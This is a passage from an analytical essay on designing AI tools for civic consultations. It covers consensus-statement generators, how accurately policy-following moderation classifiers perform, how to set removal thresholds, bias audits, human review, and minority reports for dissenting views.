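A system might represent everyone accurately and still have the wrong goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe draws on Habermas's own theory and accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and moral inclusivity. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises his objection as a conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in communicating with each other. On this account, Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus.

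Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, develops the same objection at length. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. That doesn't mean they must reach it. Palomo Hernández notes that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in 2022, and valued political dispute as a way to improve people's beliefs. Discovering that two sides can't be reconciled is therefore a legitimate result of deliberation, but it would be a failure for a machine whose purpose is to produce agreement.

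Some readers of Habermas reject this interpretation; they think he did treat consensus as the goal of communication, and criticise him for it. But the objection doesn't depend on what Habermas meant. A council deciding on the school needs to know that a fifth of residents firmly oppose the plan, and a statement that everyone can sign may leave that out.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so decided before it began that democracy's goal is consensus. This is partly unfair, because the team trained the machine to write statements people would endorse, and the convergence in their opinions was a side effect. Still, a system that learns from endorsement will learn to avoid sentences that put people off, and those often include the reasons behind a minority position.

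The designers have replied in both papers. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair, even if they don't fully agree with it. After a third of the discussions, participants said their original opinion still expressed their position better than the group's statement did.

The 2026 paper explains that "common ground" comes from linguistics, where it means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of common ground could therefore record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. Tessler and colleagues describe such statements as proposals that participants can criticise or reject, and write that AI should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

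This answers the claim that the machine can't end in disagreement, because the statement it must return can report that the group is split. It may not do so in practice, since candidate statements still have to win a vote. Among the five residents, a statement that described both sides fairly would have to beat "The school should house refugees", and the three supporters might well prefer the version without their opponents' reasons. A majority has little reason to vote for a statement that records the disagreement, so a host that wants it on record has to require it.

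## Which designs reduce wrongful suppression?

A host can require its report to record disagreement, but a filter or moderator may already have removed some of it. Wrongful suppression therefore also depends on how the host words its rules, the confidence threshold at which a filter acts, and what happens to a contribution that seems to break a rule. Several groups have measured how accurately classifiers apply written rules, but the case for minority reports rests mostly on argument.

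### Rules that name acts

A ban on "anti-refugee content" names a topic, and a moderator who applied it literally would remove the resident who wants people on the waiting list housed first. A ban on threats, harassment or incitement names an act. It would leave her statement alone and still catch the polite hint that old schools burn easily. For the school consultation, a rule on threats might read:

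> Remove a contribution that threatens anyone with physical harm or urges others to cause it, including a threat phrased as advice. Keep opposition to housing any group in the school, criticism of asylum law, and reports of threats the writer has received.

A classifier that reads policies can use this rule, unlike a conventional toxicity filter. One example is CoPE, a small open model from the company Zentropi, which takes a written policy and a text and answers 1 if the text matches the policy or 0 if it doesn't. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) trained it on policies that contradict each other. The same text might break a strict hate speech policy that covers microaggressions but comply with a narrow one that bans only violent threats against a few groups. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get one of the two wrong, so CoPE had to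 rely on the policy.

The training works only if each text has one right answer under each policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model fall back on general associations. A better rule defines the violence it bans and lists the groups it protects. To find ambiguities, the researchers had a language model reword each policy, applied both versions to the same texts, and read the texts on which the results differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two versions nearly always produced the same result.

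A host could use this test before opening a consultation. If two wordings of the same rule lead to different decisions about the waiting list statement, the rule isn't ready. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on the author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because neither can be determined from the text alone. Under the same restriction, a rule about quoted slurs would have to describe something visible in the text, such as whether the writer attributes the word to someone else.

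### How accurately do classifiers follow written rules?

Zentropi released a second version of its model in May 2026. The table compares it with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that also takes policies as input. The results come from Zentropi's own tests, published in *CoPE-B-A4B*. Precision is the share of flagged texts that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the model flagged.

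| Policy | CoPE-B: precision | CoPE-B: recall | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: precision | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 86% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Harassment | 57% | 96% | 59% | 79% |
| Toxic speech | 76% | 85% | 46% | 94% |
| Violence | 70% | 79% | 51% | 56% |

About two in five of each model's harassment flags were wrong. This is a problem for hosts because insults aimed at other participants are among the content they have most reason to stop. Zentropi discourages using its model for high-stakes decisions without human review, and has optimised it only for American English.

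Long policies cause further errors. In a test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged each text under several policies at once. It got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5 reasoning model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on machine-written chatbot conversations, with policies that averaged 29 rules, some of which made exceptions to others. The model identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases when it read a whole policy, and in 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the related rules already sorted out for it.

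A host needs to know only whether a contribution breaks any rule, which is easier than listing every rule it breaks, so these scores understate how well the models would do in practice. The models still scored better when asked about one rule at a time, which would take 100,000 queries for ten rules and 10,000 contributions. OpenAI reduces the computing it needs by having a small, fast classifier choose what the slower model reads. If the fast classifier can't remove anything itself, its false positives use extra computing time without suppressing anyone's contribution.

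Zhang and colleagues also found that models often made mistakes by matching a keyword without checking who was making a claim or whether the speaker was denying it. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had negated it or attributed it to someone else. The same mistake could cause a model to suppress an asylum seeker's report of a slur, so a host should test its exceptions as carefully as its bans.

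The best evidence on ordinary traffic comes from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, including 1,000 chosen at random, of which 2.7% were harmful. They then gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With only the names and short definitions of the harms, models flagged far more posts than the human labellers had. Adding detailed rules about scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and made the models more accurate overall.

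Even with the full policy, only 55% of the flags that Gemini 3.5, the most accurate model, made on the random posts were correct, and it caught 67% of the harmful posts. Models built specifically for safety did worse. Llama Guard's flags were correct 9% of the time under its own list of harms and 16% under Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, which is designed to follow whatever policy a customer supplies, flagged 34% of the random posts. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Shieldstral* that their small model could match or beat much larger ones with fixed lists of harms. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different material, but a host can't rely on a vendor's benchmark.

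Rules on rudeness remained hard to apply no matter how much detail the models were given. In a typical disagreement, Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe and cited an exception. Two of the researchers, judging such cases independently, agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues did not test for political bias, so detailed rules may reduce wrongful flags overall but still leave one political side with more of them than the other.

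Small hosts may struggle to write good rules from scratch. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, offers reusable "policy packs", including one on terrorist content. It also says that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for comparing these classifiers, so a city would do best to test them on a few hundred labelled contributions from an earlier consultation.

### How sure should a filter be?

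Suppose a filter estimates that a contribution has probability p of being harmful. Removing it does damage C_wrong if it is legitimate, and keeping it does damage C_miss if it is harmful. Removal does less damage on average when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the filter should remove a contribution only when p, the estimated probability that it is harmful, exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, as a host might decide for threats of violence, the threshold is 0.2. This rule is part of cost-sensitive learning, the study of decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little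 effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. A host that wants fewer wrongful removals should therefore raise the threshold first.

The ratio can change which system is better. For every 100 harmful posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, Gemini 3.5 missed 33 and wrongly flagged about 55 harmless ones. Bluesky's own system missed 88 and wrongly flagged none. If the two errors are equally bad, the systems tie at 88 mistakes each. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad and the platform removes everything flagged, Gemini does 253 units of damage and Bluesky's system 88. The study's headline result, that Gemini's F1 score was nearly three times as high, doesn't take this into account. (Bluesky's perfect precision rests on only about three flagged posts, so the comparison is rough.)

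The formula also requires a true probability, and many filter scores aren't true probabilities. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm in a test collection where half the texts are harmful. Harmful texts are then four times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. In a consultation where 2% of contributions are harmful, the same score gives odds of harm of 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 7.5%. The score would have to reach about 0.995 before the true probability was 80%. A host therefore has to recalibrate its filter on contributions to its own consultation, and again after an update. Zentropi warns its customers that thresholds set for its first model won't carry over to the second, which gives more confident answers.

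No formula can supply the ratio, because the two errors harm different people. Wrongful removals harm people who make legitimate statements and readers who never see them, while missed threats harm the people they target. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on human rights and AI moderation, Wisniak (2025) argues that such thresholds may be hard to justify without input from diverse communities. A vote of all participants wouldn't solve this, since people with very unpopular opinions and people from targeted groups are both likely to be outvoted. A small panel that includes people from both groups would have a better claim to set the ratios, one for each kind of act. The host should publish them before the consultation opens.

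### Testing both sides

A host can turn the paired test into an audit of its filter. It takes 200 contributions and writes a second version of each that reverses the stance but keeps the tone and the target. For example, "Only an idiot would put refugees in that school" becomes "Only an idiot would keep refugees out of that school." People from both camps should check the pairs, because one careless word can make a version harsher. The host then runs all 400 texts through the filter. Suppose these are the results:

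| | Second version accepted | Second version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First version accepted | 168 | 4 |
| First version rejected | 18 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 pairs in which the filter treated the two versions differently. A filter with no preference should split them about evenly. The test statistic is

(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 ≈ 8.9.

A test statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 4 would occur about four times in a thousand, so this is strong evidence of unequal treatment. The test does not measure the size of the gap, which here was 7 percentage points (the filter rejected 14% of the first versions and 7% of the second).

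A filter can pass this audit and still wrongly suppress views. With five differing pairs, even a split of five to none would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so an audit of a filter that rarely rejects anything needs many more pairs. The host should also publish the total rejection rate, since a filter that rejected all 400 texts would produce no differing pairs and pass. If the host audits twenty topics separately, it should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level.

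The same method can test the rest of the tool. The host can ask the drafting assistant to polish both versions, or add each to an otherwise identical set of contributions and check whether it appears in the summary. The Oversight Board used a similar method on a large scale, sending models the same requests about different governments. An audit doesn't fix the problems it finds. If the drafting model fails, one remedy is to train it to treat the two sides consistently, but few hosts can retrain a model themselves. Most would have to change the rule, the threshold or the vendor.

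### Milder steps than deletion

Suggested rewordings can help opponents understand each other, but they can also change the opinion in a text, and writers seldom correct the suggestions. A deliberation tool should therefore show the suggestion beside the original and publish the original unless the author chooses otherwise.

**Warnings.** Warnings allow norm repair only if the participant sees them, and a fast classifier can trigger one before she leaves the page. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that the CoPE classifier takes less than a fifth of a second. The warning can name the rule and let her submit anyway, and a moderator then reads the submission. A badly calibrated classifier would still do harm, because a participant who has written something lawful may take the warning as official disapproval and delete what she wrote.

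A host can hide a contribution behind a short notice and let readers choose whether to open it. Wisniak suggests that labels and added context could replace some removals, but doesn't test them. The threshold formula shows how a milder option changes the decision. As before, a wrongful deletion costs 4 and a miss costs 1. If hiding a legitimate statement costs 1 and hiding a harmful one prevents half of the damage, the host should leave a contribution alone when its probability of being harmful is below 0.67, hide it between 0.67 and 0.86, and delete it above 0.86. Without the option to hide, the host would start deleting at 0.8.

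**Human review.** A filter can use two thresholds and send everything between them to a person. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes a system that either filters a reported item automatically or hands it to a moderator, depending on a separate threshold for each policy. If a review counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and the moderator is always right, review is worthwhile whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.95.

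Moderators make mistakes and get tired, so the band is narrower in practice, and its width depends on how many moderators the host can afford. *QUEST* (2021) describes software that simulates review queues so that a platform can test thresholds before adopting them. Experiments in *TAR on Social Media* (2021) used a method from legal work, where lawyers use software to decide which documents to read first. On two public collections of moderated content, the method cost substantially less than reading everything in no particular order.

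Strict moderation in Polis also delays statements, and one that waits in the queue may miss most of the voters. The host could show borderline statements while reviewing them and hold back only suspected threats and attacks on other participants.

**Notice.** The Oversight Board wants AI developers to tell users clearly when a restriction has led a model to refuse or change an answer, and to name the restriction. It had earlier recommended that Meta tell users the specific reason for a removal, including whether a government had asked for it, and says Meta did this in 2024. A host should take the reason from its log of which rule it applied rather than ask the model afterwards, because models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable.

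Appeals correct only the removals that authors contest. In the imaginary consultation where a filter wrongly removed 490 contributions, if authors appealed one in ten of those removals and won every time, 441 contributions would stay removed. The host should therefore also review a random sample of uncontested removals.

### Helping dissenters speak

Deleting less content doesn't help people who are afraid to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways AI might help them. The study divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed by text chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the juniors towards a bold one. The juniors also believed that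 the seniors would decide their bonuses.

Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with either of two systems based on GPT-4o. In half of the groups, the AI posted a gentle counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the AI did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers reasoned that an ordinary anonymous channel reveals that someone in the group disagrees, but that the seniors couldn't tell a relayed message from one the AI had generated on its own.

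The table shows the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the process and the decision, but no safer. One junior said the AI's disagreement meant she wasn't the only one who stood out. The relay, which the researchers had expected to protect juniors best, made them feel less safe and more marginalised than having no AI. Seniors' ratings barely changed.

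The interviews suggest why. Juniors hoped that their ideas would carry more weight coming from the AI, but the group passed over them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn, and the conversation might have moved on by then. One complained that the AI made her idea sound too formal. Juniors typed somewhat more with the relay, about 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but they did not send more messages, and the difference in length was not significant under a stricter statistical test.

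Neither system gave juniors much more power, since the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Each system had only 12 juniors, who defended opinions the researchers had assigned them. In a city consultation, most participants don't know each other and nobody controls anyone's pay, so fear may affect them differently. The result still counts against secretly presenting residents' views as a machine's. Doing so would deceive the other participants, who might discount the views because they think a machine produced them.

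Counterarguments openly labeled as AI-generated look more promising. For example, a host could have the tool post the question "What would someone on the waiting list say about this?" But models tend to miss arguments that only one or two people would make, so the tool may raise familiar objections and leave a participant with a rarer one as isolated as before.

### Publishing what was rejected, and who disagreed

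A useful rejection record has one row for each rejected contribution, with the date, the rule the host applied, whether software or a person decided, how long the decision took, and the result of any appeal. An outsider could then see, for example, that a host had rejected 300 statements as duplicates and four as threats. A single total would not show this difference. An outsider who could also read the 300 statements could check whether they were in fact duplicates.

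Publishing rejected texts can intimidate the target of a threat again or identify a victim of harassment. The host can publish in full whatever it rejected as repetitive, unclear or off topic, then briefly describe the rest and let an independent panel read the originals. The panel can check a random sample. If it finds 20 mistakes in 200 rejections, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%. It should sample each camp's rejections separately, or it may miss a filter that mostly harms a small camp.

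A rejection record can't show what a summary left out, so a host can print minority reports beside the summary, as courts publish dissenting opinions. The people who hold a minority view write a short statement of it or approve one that an AI has drafted. Disagreement is hard to record in a consensus statement mainly because the majority has to approve the text, but the majority doesn't vote on a minority report.

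The host has to decide in advance which groups qualify for a report. It could offer one to any group above a published size, or use proportional selection of statements to find the groups. A lower size threshold protects rarer views but makes the document longer, and officials may stop reading. Giving the reports equal space can also suggest that they have equal support, so each should state how many participants endorsed it, as in "Thirty of 1,000 participants want a clinic."

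Contacting the authors takes work and requires contact details, which an anonymous consultation won't have. In that case the host can quote the original statements with their vote tallies, which takes less work and avoids a paraphrase that nobody has approved.

### Who pays for permissive rules?

All of these designs except the audits favour keeping contributions, and the people those contributions attack may object that they will bear the harm. Wisniak lists self-censorship and departures by targeted people among the effects of removing too little, and a rejection record won't show either.

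Some designs are less open to this objection than others. Rules that prohibit specific acts, such as threats or attempts to drive people out, apply even when the language is political. Holding suspected attacks on participants for human review protects the target while a moderator decides, though it delays the author's post. Separate thresholds for each act let a host set a lower bar for holding a threat than for acting on an insult to the mayor.

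Hiding a statement behind a click only partly solves the problem. A refugee can avoid reading a statement that calls her a parasite, but she knows that the city has left it up and that her neighbours can read it. Automatic counterarguments could make matters worse. If most participants support housing refugees, a tool that argues against the majority will keep producing reasons to turn them away, and some of its readers will be refugees. A host that uses such a tool should confine it to questions of policy and never have it argue against anyone's equal standing. Minority reports need the same limit because they put a view in an official document.

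Targeted people can also help write the rules, but this puts work on them. The participants who explained hurtful remarks to Das and colleagues drew on religious texts, oral histories and their own experience. When 15 people from majority and minority communities later tested the resulting feedback, their opinions of it differed by ethnicity but not by religion. A host that asks for this help should pay for it, and shouldn't assume that one community's explanations will work for another.

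The host should also try to learn why people left. It can ask everyone who registered, including those who stopped taking part, whether anything they read made them leave, and compare the answers across groups. Self-reported reasons are weak evidence, but without them the host would set its cost ratio knowing only about the people it removed.
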